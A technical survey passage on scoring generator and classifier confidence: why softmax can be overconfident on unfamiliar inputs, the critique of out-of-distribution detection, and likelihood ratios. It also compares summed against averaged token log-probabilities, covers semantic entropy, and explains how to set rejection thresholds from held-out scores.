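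Not all classifiers behave this way. Radial basis function networks compute each logit as a weighted sum of bump-shaped functions centered on the training points. Far from every training point, these functions fade to zero and the probability of each of K classes approaches 1/K, as the four-step argument predicts. Whether the argument holds therefore depends on the kind of network, even among networks that fit the training data equally well.

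The theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without limit, so Hein and colleagues note that it doesn't apply directly to images, whose pixel values have a maximum. Text is at least as restricted, because each token comes from a fixed vocabulary and is mapped to a fixed vector, which a writer can't scale up. The proof also doesn't cover the attention and normalization layers in transformers. The theorem refutes the general claim that distance from the training data lowers a network's confidence, but it doesn't establish how often a text generator is overconfident on unfamiliar text.

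### Drifting toward a default answer

On image benchmarks, softmax confidence detects unfamiliar inputs better than guessing, so it contains some information about lack of knowledge. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) point out in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* that its AUROC is between 75% and 99%, compared with 50% for guessing, and that methods designed to capture uncertainty typically add only 1 to 5 points.

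Pearce and colleagues explain the drop in confidence on unfamiliar images partly by the way deep networks filter their inputs. The later layers respond to features that distinguish the training classes. An unfamiliar image has few of those features, or has them in unusual combinations, so the activations in the last layer tend to be weaker. Weaker activations shrink the logits, which makes the softmax flatter. If the logits for three classes are 4, 1 and 0, the top class has a probability of 0.94. Halving them to 2, 0.5 and 0 lowers it to 0.74. Pearce and colleagues also ran about 100 million random 9-by-9-pixel images through a digit classifier, and the ones it was most confident about all contained traces of digits.

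They then measured what causes the remaining failures. Across five small image datasets, each used in turn as the familiar one, softmax entropy had an average AUROC of 88.4%. They attributed 4.2 points of the shortfall to unfamiliar images that fell where the softmax is confident, together with real ambiguity in the familiar images. The other 7.4 points came from overlap, where a familiar and an unfamiliar image produce nearly the same activations in the last layer. No score computed from that layer can separate such a pair. Networks pretrained on a large image collection avoided most of both problems, with an average AUROC above 99%. But the test conditions were favorable for a confidence score, because the unfamiliar images came from unrelated datasets and the familiar ones were rarely ambiguous.

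In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) propose more generally that a network's predictions tend to approach a constant as inputs move away from the training data. This constant is often close to the optimal constant solution, the best prediction anyone could make without seeing the input. For a classifier, that solution is the frequency of each label in the training data. With ten equally common classes, each would get a probability of 10%.

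Kang and colleagues tested convolutional networks and transformers on eight datasets, all images except for one set of Amazon reviews. They measured how unfamiliar a test set was by training a small model to distinguish it from the training data. The more easily this model could do so, the closer the networks' predictions were to the optimal constant. The signal from unfamiliar inputs shrank from layer to layer because it aligned poorly with the directions that the weights amplify. This left mostly the biases, which each layer adds regardless of the input, and the biases alone produced an output close to the optimal constant. Kang and colleagues also proved a version of this for simplified ReLU networks. Their proof limits the size of the inputs, so it doesn't contradict the theorem of Hein and colleagues.

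Kang and colleagues expect this pattern for inputs with many dimensions, and assume that the mix of correct labels stays about the same. Adversarial images, which an attacker alters to mislead the network, were an exception. They produced stronger signals than normal images and moved the predictions away from the constant. One kind of pixel noise had the same effect in a network that estimates age from face photographs, perhaps because the network treated rough texture as wrinkles.

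The evidence from text is thin. Kang and colleagues kept only the unfamiliar Amazon reviews that the network had misclassified, to make the shift in the data larger, so it is impossible to tell whether the predictions moved toward the constant because the reviews were unfamiliar or because they were hard. None of the experiments involved a network that generates sequences.

Even where the pattern holds, confidence falls only if the constant prediction is itself uncertain. If 95% of the training labels are "not spam", a classifier that ignores its input will predict "not spam" with 95% confidence. A generator that ignores its input writes whatever is common among the training outputs. Each token helps predict the next, so a stock phrase could get a high score. This might explain why the BBC summarizer writes "All images are copyrighted" for articles from other sources, if that sentence is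 common in its training summaries.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, show how much a model's default prediction on unfamiliar inputs depends on its training data. They fine-tuned the language model Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions with answers A to D, and counted a question as unfamiliar if the model did poorly on it before fine-tuning. In one version of the training data, the answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over the four letters; in the other, half were B and half were C. The less familiar a new question was, the closer each model's predictions came to the distribution of answers it had seen for unfamiliar training questions.

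These defaults affect which answers a threshold rejects. On a completely unfamiliar question, a model that has defaulted to an even spread gives its answer a log-probability of −1.39, while one that has defaulted to B and C gives −0.69. A threshold of −1 rejects the first model's answer and accepts the second's, though both are blind guesses. In another experiment, the researchers labeled the unfamiliar training questions "I don't know", and the model increasingly gave that reply as new questions became less familiar. A model trained this way could assign its highest log-probabilities to its replies to the questions it knows least about. That is harmless if the system recognizes "I don't know" as an abstention, but it can't do so from the log-probability alone.

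### The "wrong questions" critique and its reception

Li and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that no adjustment to the score can fix these problems. A classifier trained only to distinguish cars from trucks need not learn what distinguishes a dog from a truck. If a dog has the features that the classifier uses to recognize trucks, the classifier will confidently label it a truck. Its output can express uncertainty about which label fits, but not the probability that the input came from outside the training distribution.

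Researchers measured how much information a model's internal features lack by training a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. Seeing unfamiliar images in training gave the classifier an unfair advantage, yet even with features from their largest model, pretrained on images from across the internet, its AUROC on a hard test set was more than 5 points below perfect. Ordinary confidence scores did much worse. Across 14 models, thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

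Li and colleagues also reject epistemic uncertainty as a remedy. They argue that with unlimited training data, only one setting of a network's weights would be plausible, so epistemic uncertainty would fall to zero even though unfamiliar inputs would still exist. In an experiment with a single trainable layer, detection of unfamiliar inputs did get worse as the training set grew. The argument is strongest for models like that one, where familiar data can determine all of the weights. With a more flexible model, many different behaviors outside the training region could remain plausible, however much data it received from inside. Another proposed remedy, training on examples of unfamiliar inputs, improved detection on most of their benchmarks but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on distorted versions of familiar images, which the network should have been able to handle.

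Later papers mostly accept the critique or add to it. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) does not use OOD detection to measure epistemic uncertainty, arguing that OOD detection concerns inputs while epistemic uncertainty concerns labels. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) adds that the AUROC for detection depends on the kind of unfamiliar data as well as the quality of the score. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) comes closest to a reply, attributing part of the failure to a faulty benchmark. One widely used test set counted a class from the training data as unfamiliar, and correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper presents this finding as complementary to the critique, but it also means that some dramatic failures in the literature may be due to errors in the tests. Practice has changed less than opinion. *probly* (November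 2026) still describes OOD detection as a standard task for evaluating uncertainty and uses it that way.

How far the critique applies to rejecting a generator's outputs depends on why they are being rejected. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) describes classifiers trained on noisy labels whose low-confidence errors on familiar images get the same scores as unfamiliar images. This is a serious flaw in a detector of unfamiliar inputs, but it matters much less in a system meant only to discard bad outputs, because both groups should be rejected. A confident answer to an unfamiliar input is a problem for both purposes. Generators may be somewhat less prone to it than a car-truck classifier, since writing a good summary or translation requires more information from the input than choosing between two labels does, but the experiments of Li and colleagues don't test this.

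### Why modeling the input is no simple cure

If the trouble is that p(y|x) leaves out p(x), an obvious remedy is to train a second model on the inputs alone and reject any input to which it assigns low probability, as Bishop proposed in 1994. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that this can fail completely. In their experiment, they trained Glow, a model that computes the exact likelihood of an image, on CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles) and tested it on SVHN (photographs of house numbers).

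A model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs assigned higher probability to images of house numbers than to new CIFAR-10 photographs. The house numbers averaged 2.39 bits per dimension and the photographs 3.46, where a lower number means a more probable image. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the total difference is about 3,300 bits. A model trained on pictures of clothing likewise assigned higher probability to handwritten digits than to clothing, at 1.83 bits per dimension against 2.96. Two other types of generative model showed the same pattern. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher probability to CIFAR-10 photographs.

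*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) traced a similar failure to image backgrounds. For a model trained on images of clothing, an image's likelihood depended heavily on how many of its pixels were black (a correlation of 0.85), and images of digits are mostly black. The same problem appeared in DNA, where a sequence's likelihood depended on its proportion of the letters G and C, which unrelated bacteria can share.

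Their solution is to train a second, background model on copies of the training data in which they have replaced some of the pixels or letters at random, typically 10% to 20%. This destroys the specific patterns but preserves the general statistics. The score is the difference between the two log-likelihoods:

LLR(x) = log p_θ(x) − log p_θ₀(x)

Here θ is the original model and θ₀ the background model. As an invented example, suppose a familiar DNA sequence has a log-likelihood of −320 under the original model and −335 under the background model, while an unfamiliar one has −318 and −317. The original model gives the unfamiliar sequence a slightly higher log-likelihood. Subtracting the background log-likelihoods gives ratio scores of 15 for the familiar sequence and −1 for the unfamiliar one, so the ratio correctly ranks the familiar sequence higher.

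For telling house numbers apart from CIFAR-10 images, the ratio raised the AUROC from 0.095 to 0.931. For detecting DNA from newly discovered bacteria, it raised the AUROC less, from 0.626 to 0.755. An ordinary classifier's confidence, p(y|x), had an AUROC of 0.634 on the same DNA, about the same as the 0.626 for p(x), even though only p(x) is a model of the inputs.

The ratio works better than p(x) alone, even when p(x) is modeled perfectly. By Bayes' rule, whether an input is more likely to be unfamiliar than familiar depends on its probability under both sources, and p(x) describes only the familiar one. In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and unfamiliar ones a normal distribution with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Rejecting improbable inputs under the exact familiar distribution gives an AUROC of 0.86, because it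 rejects −2 as readily as 2. The ratio of the two densities gives 0.92.

*Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (Zhang and Wischik, 2022) concludes that the likelihood ratio is the principled method and that low density is not the right test. To use the ratio, someone has to decide what the alternative to the familiar data looks like. Ren, Liu and colleagues made that decision when they chose how to corrupt the training data, and they tuned the amount of corruption on other unfamiliar data. A choice that works well for DNA from new bacteria may not suit human DNA that contaminates a sample taken from the host.

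### Tasks that favor the method

A log-probability threshold is most likely to work when each input has one right answer. A well-trained network can then give nearly all of its probability to one output on familiar inputs, so a low score is less likely to have a harmless cause. Short outputs also help because they leave fewer ways to word the same answer.

With a narrow input language, such as arithmetic formulas or dates, the training data can cover most forms of valid input. Familiar inputs then score consistently high, and a strict threshold rejects few of them. The results of Pearce and colleagues fit this only loosely. Their classifier's maximum probability detected unfamiliar images with an AUROC of 96% when the familiar images were handwritten digits, but only 79% when they were photographs in 100 classes. A narrow language helps less with near misses such as 52×57), the leaf formula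 without its opening bracket.

The training outputs should also be varied, so that a network falling back on its default answer gets a low score. Developers can check this by counting how often the most common output appears. In the formula solver, the end symbol ω made up about half of the Solver's training targets. A Solver that ignored its input would write ω with a log-probability of about −0.7, well above the arithmetic threshold of −2.

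## Sum, average or minimum: making one score from many tokens

FastNRS sums the log-probabilities of the characters in each value its Solver writes. Those values are only a few characters long, so averaging instead would probably change few decisions. With longer outputs, summing and averaging can rank the same outputs in opposite orders.

Let ℓ_t be the log-probability of token t, given the input and the earlier tokens, and let T be the number of tokens. Four simple rules are:

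sum = ℓ_1 + ℓ_2 + … + ℓ_T

average = (ℓ_1 + ℓ_2 + … + ℓ_T) / T

minimum = the lowest ℓ_t

low quantile = the k-th lowest ℓ_t, where k is a fixed fraction of T, rounded up

The sum is the sequence log-probability. The average is the length-normalized log-probability, which translation researchers also call Seq-Logprob. The table below applies all four rules to three invented outputs, using the 10% quantile.

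| Output | Token probabilities | Sum | Average | Minimum | 10% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 at 0.9 | −0.32 | −0.105 | −0.105 | −0.105 |
| B | 30 at 0.98 | −0.61 | −0.020 | −0.020 | −0.020 |
| C | 29 at 0.999, one at 0.2 | −1.64 | −0.055 | −1.609 | −0.001 |
| Ranking | | A, B, C | B, C, A | B, A, C | C, B, A |

Suppose the doubtful token in C is a digit in a date. The model gave that digit a probability of 20%, yet the average ranks C above A because the 29 easy tokens dilute the doubtful one. In a 300-token output with the same doubtful digit, the average would be −0.006, better than B's. The quantile doesn't reflect the digit's low probability, since it uses the third-lowest value among the 30 tokens.

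The sum has the opposite weakness. Adding a token can never raise it, so long outputs score low even when every token is likely. If every token has a probability of 0.98, the sum falls below −2, the FastNRS threshold for arithmetic, at 99 tokens.

The minimum detects the doubtful digit, but it also depends on length, because a longer output has more chances to contain a low-probability token. If each token independently had a 2% chance of falling below some level, 6% of 3-token outputs would contain such a token, compared with 45% of 30-token outputs. In prose, a token may also have low probability only because another word would have fit too.

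If one wrong token spoils the whole output, as in arithmetic, the sum of the token log-probabilities is the natural choice, because it is the log of the chance that every token is right, provided the token probabilities are calibrated. The average makes more sense when a user cares about the proportion of wrong words, as in a rough transcript.

Some rules fall between the sum and the average. *LBR* (2026), a paper on language models that recommend items by writing their titles, describes a common one that divides the sum by T to the power α. An α of 0 gives the sum, and an α of 1 gives the average. The paper found that this normalization can favor long titles, and that the best recommendations often came with α close to 0. It attributes the bias to treating all tokens as equally informative.

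Bakman, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *MARS*, weight the tokens by their meaning instead. If a model answers "Mars is the Red Planet" when asked which planet has that name, only "Mars" answers the question. Their method masks each phrase in turn and uses a second model to estimate how much the answer suffers. Each token then gets the weight

w_t = 1/(2T) + u_t/2

where u_t is its share of the importance. The weights add up to 1, so the score is a weighted average. If the doubtful digit in C had all the importance, C would score −0.83 and rank last. Bakman and colleagues report that this weighting improved uncertainty estimates for five language models on three question-answering datasets. It requires a separate model that can judge which words matter, which is easier to build for trivia questions than for computer code.

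### The case for the sum

*Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter, 2024) derives the sum from the theory of scoring rules. A scoring rule S(p, y′) sets the penalty for predicting the distribution p when the outcome is y′. It is proper if predicting the true distribution gives the lowest expected penalty.

Their derivation starts with a model with weights w and a set of alternative weights w̃ that are also plausible given the training data. They draw outputs y′ from the model and compute the expected penalty under the alternatives, which splits into two terms:

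E[S(p(y|x, w̃), y′)] = E[S(p(y|x, w), y′)] + E[S(p(y|x, w̃), y′) − S(p(y|x, w), y′)]

The first term measures aleatoric uncertainty. It is the penalty the model's predictions would receive on its own outputs. The second is the extra penalty because other plausible weights predict differently. The second term is hard to estimate for a large network, so Aichberger and colleagues drop it, as does most work on language models.

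What remains depends on the scoring rule. The usual choice is the logarithmic score, −log p(y′), which turns the first term into the entropy of the distribution over all possible outputs. Estimating it requires generating many outputs for each input. Aichberger and colleagues use the zero-one score instead, which is 0 if y′ is the most probable output y* and 1 otherwise. The first term then becomes

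1 − p(y*|x)

The zero-one uncertainty, 1 − p(y*|x), ranks inputs in the same order as −log p(y*|x), the negative log-likelihood of the most probable output. If a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the zero-one uncertainty is 0.3 and the negative log-likelihood is 0.36. The entropy, which uses all three probabilities, is 0.80.

Finding y* exactly would mean searching an enormous number of sequences. Aichberger and colleagues approximate it by greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at every step, and call the result G-NLL:

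G-NLL = −Σ_t log max p(y_t | y_1, …, y_{t−1}, x)

G-NLL is the sequence log-probability of the greedy output with its sign reversed. The derivation therefore gives a principled reason to use the sum to measure how much probability a model puts on one output. It gives much less reason to use the sum to detect unfamiliar inputs, because the term that Aichberger and colleagues drop represents epistemic uncertainty.

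The tests of G-NLL used trivia questions, elementary math problems and questions from Google Search. Six models each answered once in short phrases and once in full sentences. G-NLL separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.721, compared with 0.707 for the best of five methods that sample ten outputs per question. When the system kept only the 80% of answers with the best scores, average accuracy was 72.9% with G-NLL and 72.0% with the best sampling method.

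G-NLL beat all the sampling methods in 10 of 12 comparisons on short answers, but in only 3 of 6 on full-sentence answers, where its AUROC was between 0.56 and 0.65. A threshold on such a score would reject many good answers for each bad one it caught.

Dividing by length gave worse results in all 18 comparisons. The drop was at most 0.015 for short answers but between 0.023 and 0.120 for full sentences, where the average log-probability was often barely better than guessing. Aichberger and colleagues attribute this to dilution, as with output C. Most tokens in a sentence are easy to predict, and the few hard ones carry most of the information about errors.

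Other recent comparisons agree in part. *UMAS* (2026), which measures uncertainty in systems of several cooperating language models, also found that AUROC fell when it switched from summed to per-token log-probabilities. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) uses token probabilities within a more complex score. There, the choice between summed and per-token log-probabilities changed the AUROC by at most 0.01 on short answers to questions about images.

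### The case for the average

The strongest evidence for averaging comes from translation and speech recognition. In *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, Malinin and Gales (2020) argue that distributions over long sequences can have higher entropy than distributions over short ones, so a fair comparison requires uncertainty per token. They trained an ensemble of ten English-German translators and another of six English speech recognizers. The networks in each ensemble differ only in their random starting weights, and the system averages their predictions.

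Malinin and Gales first tested whether the score identified bad outputs. They replaced outputs with correct references, starting with the least confident, and measured how quickly overall quality rose. Their prediction rejection ratio is 100% for a perfect ordering and 0% for a random one. The table gives this ratio for the ensemble's log-probability of its best output, both summed and averaged over tokens.

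| Task | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Speech, clean audiobooks | 56.3% | 68.5% |
| Speech, harder audiobooks | 54.4% | 76.0% |
| Speech, recorded meetings | 26.6% | 66.8% |
| Translation, news | 30.7% | 46.6% |

These results seem to contradict those of Aichberger and colleagues, possibly because the two groups defined errors differently. Aichberger and colleagues marked trivia answers right or wrong. Malinin and Gales measured speech recognition by word error rate, the number of mistakes divided by the number of words, and translation by BLEU, which measures the overlap with a reference translation. Word error rate is itself an average over words, so it makes sense that an average predicts it better. This is an inference, since neither paper compares the two kinds of target on the same outputs.

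Malinin and Gales also tested whether the score detects unfamiliar inputs. For this test, they combined the scores of several candidate outputs, 20 for speech and 5 for translation. The AUROC treats unfamiliar inputs as the positive class, so a value below 50% means the system was more confident on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones.

| Unfamiliar input | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Harder audiobooks, to the speech recognizer | 73.5% | 76.3% |
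| Recorded meetings, to the speech recognizer | 89.8% | 97.9% |
| French speech, to the speech recognizer | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| Transcribed speech, to the translator | 55.5% | 74.1% |
| English with the words shuffled, to the translator | 68.7% | 82.7% |
| French text, to the translator | 50.9% | 21.7% |
| German text, to the translator | 37.1% | 34.9% |

Averaging helped in every case except the last two, where the inputs were French and German. The English-German translator tended to copy these sentences into its output word for word, with high confidence, so a threshold would accept untranslated French more readily than ordinary translated news. Malinin and Gales suggest that the sum did less badly because a long sentence is more likely to contain a word that the translator fails to copy, and that word lowers the sum more than the average. Still, the sum did about as well as guessing on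 French and worse than guessing on German.

They describe French as the one exception to the benefit of averaging. For the ensemble's own log-probability, averaging also did slight harm on German, but it helped with the scores that measure disagreement within the ensemble. One of these is reverse mutual information, a measure that Malinin and Gales introduced:

RMI = E[log P̄(y|x) − log P(y|x, θ)]

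P̄ is the ensemble's combined prediction, θ is the weights of one member, and the expectation is over the members and the outputs drawn from P̄. RMI is zero if all the networks agree, however unsure they are, and grows as their predictions diverge. Averaged over length, RMI detected French text with an AUROC of 79.6%, German text with 89.2% and shuffled English with 96.5%.

The networks apparently agreed less about unfamiliar sentences than their combined confidence suggested. But an English-French ensemble copied German so confidently that RMI scored only 67.8% and the ensemble's log-probability only 14.5%. Although RMI was the best score for detecting unfamiliar inputs, it was worse than the averaged log-probability at finding bad translations in the same experiment, with a rejection ratio of 30.4% against 46.6%.

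### Length as a signal and as a bias

Dividing by length does not make a score independent of length. In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) fitted straight lines to language models' uncertainty scores as a function of output length. For German-English translation with Llama 3.1 8B, uncertainty based on the sum rose with length (slope 0.445 on normalized scales), while perplexity, which is based on the average, fell (slope −0.076). Translation quality hardly depended on length, so neither trend was useful.

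The average may favor long outputs because they have more late tokens, which are easier to predict. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) found that average token log-probability rose steadily from the beginning of a response to its end.

Vashurin and colleagues correct a score by subtracting the uncertainty that its length predicts:

corrected uncertainty = u − (αT + β)

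Here u is the original uncertainty, and α and β come from a line fitted to earlier outputs. Suppose the line predicts an uncertainty of 0.05 per token plus 0.3. A 40-token output with an uncertainty of 2.5 is 0.2 above its predicted value of 2.3. A 10-token output with an uncertainty of 1.2 is 0.4 above its predicted value of 0.8. The shorter output is therefore more suspect after the correction, although its original uncertainty is lower.

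For translation, the correction raised the sum's rejection ratio by an average of 9 to 18 points, depending on the quality measure, and perplexity's by 2 to 5 points. The gains for summaries were small. The correction needed only scores and lengths, not examples of good and bad translations.

Mathematics needs a different correction because accuracy falls as solutions get longer. Vashurin and colleagues therefore fit a second line that predicts quality from length, and use it to add back the part of the length trend that reflects real differences in quality. This requires solutions already marked right or wrong. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the sum gained nothing from the procedure, while perplexity gained 9 points. This is probably because the sum already penalizes long solutions, which are more often wrong on these problems.

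In some mathematics tests, length alone separates right from wrong solutions almost as well as the model's probabilities do. In *TokUR*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared several scores on solutions by Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model. One score was based only on length, with shorter solutions rated as more trustworthy.

| Problem set | Average | Length alone | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
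| MATH500 | 55.4% | 76.3% | 79.4% |
| GSM8K | 69.0% | 65.7% | 73.7% |
| DeepScaleR | 53.8% | 78.7% | 82.6% |

On MATH500 and DeepScaleR, the sum's AUROC is only three or four points higher than that of a token count. Most of the gain between the first and last columns could therefore come from length rather than from extra information that summing extracts from the probabilities.

Tests that control for length support this reading. In *U-Space* (2026), length alone predicted correctness with an AUROC of 68.6%, only a point behind the TokUR method, which runs the model five times. After the researchers controlled for length, its AUROC fell to 52.4%. *UMAS* sorted answers into four groups by length and found that the AUROC of length alone dropped from 66.3% to 56.0% within groups.

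Whether the sum's penalty on length is a flaw depends on the use. If long solutions are usually attempts at hard problems, rejecting them removes errors, so length is a useful signal. But the signal is unreliable, because a user who asks for every step in full will get longer solutions and lower sums even if the answers are just as good. Length is also weak evidence that an input is unfamiliar, since a hard problem can be typical of the training data.

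Length can also distort the tests of these scores. To compute an AUROC, researchers must first label each answer as right or wrong, and many do this by measuring word overlap with a reference answer. Suppose the reference is "Paris" and a model writes "The capital city of France is Paris". The answer contains all of the reference, but only one of the answer's seven words is in the reference. The F1 score, which combines these two proportions, is 0.25, so with the common cutoff of 0.5 this correct answer counts as wrong. The sum also tends to be lower for longer answers, so a low sum here is counted as detecting an error even though the answer is correct.

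In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) proved that random labeling mistakes only add noise to the AUROC, but that mistakes correlated with the uncertainty score bias it. They compared eight uncertainty scores under seven ways of labeling answers, and had people judge 450 answers. Scores based only on length were competitive when answers were labeled by word overlap or text similarity. Labels from another language model agreed best with the human judgments, and under those labels the length scores came last.

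This may account for part of G-NLL's advantage. On short answers, G-NLL beat the best sampling method by an average of 0.013 when Aichberger and colleagues labeled the answers by word overlap, but by only 0.005 when a language model labeled them. Averaging hurts performance more on full sentences, and word overlap can't explain that because a language model labeled all of those answers. A real relation between length and correctness could still contribute.

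### How the decoding method changes the score

Any score from a single output depends on how the system chose that output. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step and can miss the most probable sequence. Suppose the first token is either "The", with probability 0.6, or "A", with probability 0.4. If the best continuation of "The" has probability 0.5 and the best continuation of "A" has probability 0.9, the greedy output has a joint probability of 0.30, while the alternative has 0.36. Beam search keeps several partial outputs and could find the more probable one.

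Sampling picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the same input can get very different scores. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the greedy output always scores −0.36, but a sampled one scores −0.36, −1.61 or −2.30. With a threshold of −1, the system would reject its sampled output three times in ten. Rejecting those particular outputs may be reasonable, because less probable answers are more likely to be wrong, but the variation is only noise when the score is used to judge the input.

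Aichberger and colleagues compared greedy decoding, sampling and beam search on trivia questions, with one output per question. The score of a greedy output separated right from wrong answers significantly better than the score of a sampled one, and beam search improved on greedy decoding only slightly. Across all their tasks, the average AUROC was 0.709 for beam search with five candidates and 0.721 for greedy decoding. These two figures are not strictly comparable, because the answers being judged also differed, but they give little reason to use the extra computation that beam search needs. Changing the decoding method also requires a new threshold, because the scores will have a different distribution.

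### Paraphrases and semantic entropy

The zero-one score counts every output except the most probable one as a miss, even if it means the same thing. In ordinary language, this can make a confident model look unsure. Consider two questions with invented probabilities:

| Question | Possible outputs | Top log-probability | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of France? | "Paris" 0.40, "It's Paris" 0.35, "The capital is Paris" 0.20, "Lyon" 0.05 | −0.92 | 0.20 |
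| When did the bridge open? | "1912" 0.40, "1913" 0.35, "1911" 0.25 | −0.92 | 1.08 |

The most probable output has the same log-probability in both cases, but the model gives a total of 95% to Paris and is undecided about the year. No threshold on this log-probability can separate the two cases. Averaging the log-probability over tokens can't either, if the two top outputs are equally long.

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed in 2023, addresses this problem in four steps. The system samples several outputs for the same input. A second model decides which of them mean the same thing and groups them into clusters. The system then adds up the probabilities within each cluster, and finally computes the entropy of the clusters:

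semantic entropy = −Σ_c P(c|x) log P(c|x)

If all the outputs have the same meaning, the semantic entropy is zero, even if their wording differs. The method requires several generations per input and relies on the second model to recognize paraphrases.

Semantic entropy also requires combining the token log-probabilities of each output, by either sum or average. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) uses the average, because long outputs would otherwise contribute too much to the entropy. Discrete semantic entropy ignores the token probabilities and counts how many of the sampled outputs fall into each cluster. If eight of ten outputs give the answer Paris, that cluster gets a probability of 80%.

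The discrete version was the strongest sampling method overall in the tests by Aichberger and colleagues. It did better than G-NLL for three of the six models when they answered in full sentences, but for none when they answered in short phrases. This would make sense if paraphrases are the problem, since a full sentence leaves more room for rewording. Aichberger and colleagues also describe a semantic version of their own measure, which uses the most probable meaning instead of the most probable wording. They leave open whether it can be estimated with little computation, and for now it also requires several outputs.

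### When the most probable output is empty

For long texts, the most probable output can be useless. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) searched exhaustively for the most probable German translations of English sentences, and for 51.8% of the sentences that translation was empty. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, found the same for 57.7% of sentences with a Chinese-to-English model. The most probable response of LLaMA-7B, a general language model, was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 instructions. The rates were lower, at 16% and 7.7%, for two versions of the model fine-tuned to follow instructions.

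Summing token log-probabilities can rank an empty output above a good translation. An empty output consists only of the end marker, so if that marker has a probability of 0.001 at the first step, the output has a log-probability of −6.9. A good translation of 30 tokens with a probability of 0.75 each scores lower, at −8.6, even though the model would produce the empty output only once in a thousand samples.

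Yoshida and colleagues show that this can happen even if a model has learned its training distribution perfectly. Suppose a sentence has 20 equally good translations, and the training data contain one of 10 bad outputs in a fraction ε of cases. Each good translation has a probability of (1 − ε)/20 and each bad output has a probability of ε/10, so a bad output is the most probable one only if ε exceeds one third. A scientific paper might have 2¹⁰⁰ good abstracts. With the same 10 bad outputs, a bad one is then the most probable if ε is greater than about 8 × 10⁻³⁰, and no real dataset could have so little contamination.

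Their measurements fit this explanation. The empty translation was more often the most probable output for longer source sentences, even though its probability fell as sentences got longer. The probability of any single good translation fell faster, because long sentences have many good translations. When LLaMA-7B's most probable output was not empty, the prompt usually asked for a fact with a single answer.

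This limits the theoretical case for the sum. In short question answering, the greedy output may well be close to the most probable one, as the derivation of G-NLL assumes. In open-ended writing, the most probable output may be empty. The greedy output is then useful only because the search missed the optimum, and a more thorough search would find worse text with a higher log-probability.

Ordinary decoding rarely returns an empty output, but the same mechanism favors truncated sentences, stock phrases and copies of the input, all of which a threshold on the sum may accept. Averaging removes the advantage of short outputs but not that of copies, which are about as long as a real translation. Yoshida and colleagues found that the most probable translation of a given length was nearly always fluent if that length was sufficient, although they could search only up to 12 tokens. This suggests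 comparing an output's score with those of other outputs of similar length. A system can detect empty outputs and exact copies without a score, using a simple string comparison.

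## Setting the threshold from scores on known data

A developer who has chosen a score can set the rejection threshold using the model's scores on its training samples, its scores on a held-out set, or outputs that someone has marked right or wrong. With unlabeled scores, the developer can only control how often the system rejects familiar inputs, while labeled outputs also make it possible to aim for a given error rate. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) also describes the reverse problem of fixing a minimum coverage and then minimizing selective risk.

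### A cut-off from the training scores

The simplest procedure sets the threshold at a value that nearly all the training samples' scores exceed. Developers pick this value by eye from a plot or use a low quantile, such as the value that 1% of the scores fall below. Petruzzellis and colleagues chose the formula solver's four thresholds from training scores. This procedure gives no guarantee for new inputs.

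A fitted model scores its training data higher than new data from the same source, because training raises the probability of those particular outputs, including details that don't recur in new data. A cut-off set at a quantile of the training scores therefore rejects a larger share of new inputs than intended.

Suppose the scores, with their signs reversed, follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.1 on the training samples and 0.2 on new samples from the same source. The share of scores below −t is then

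training samples: e^(−t/0.1)

new samples: e^(−t/0.2)

At t = 0.46, 1% of training samples score below −t, so the cut-off is −0.46. 10% of new samples fall below it. The average scores differ by a factor of two, but the rejection rates differ by a factor of ten because the cut-off is far out in the tail.

The gap between scores on training data and held-out data may be small if the model has seen each training sample only once or twice. A developer needs held-out samples to check this, and may as well use those samples to set the threshold.

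Training logs are usually the wrong source of scores for setting the threshold, because they record the log-probability of the reference output, while the deployed system scores the model's own output. The reference is often less probable than the model's own output, so a threshold based on the logs would tend to be too loose.

### A quantile of the held-out scores

The second procedure needs n held-out samples and a tolerated rejection rate α for familiar inputs:

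1. Run the finished system on the held-out inputs, with the same decoding method as in real use.
2. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest.
3. Compute ℓ = (n + 1)α, rounded down to a whole number.
4. Set the threshold to the ℓ-th lowest score, and reject any new output that scores below it.

With 999 held-out scores and α = 1%, ℓ is 10, so the system rejects new outputs that score below the 10th lowest held-out score. A new in-distribution input then has at most a 1% chance of rejection.

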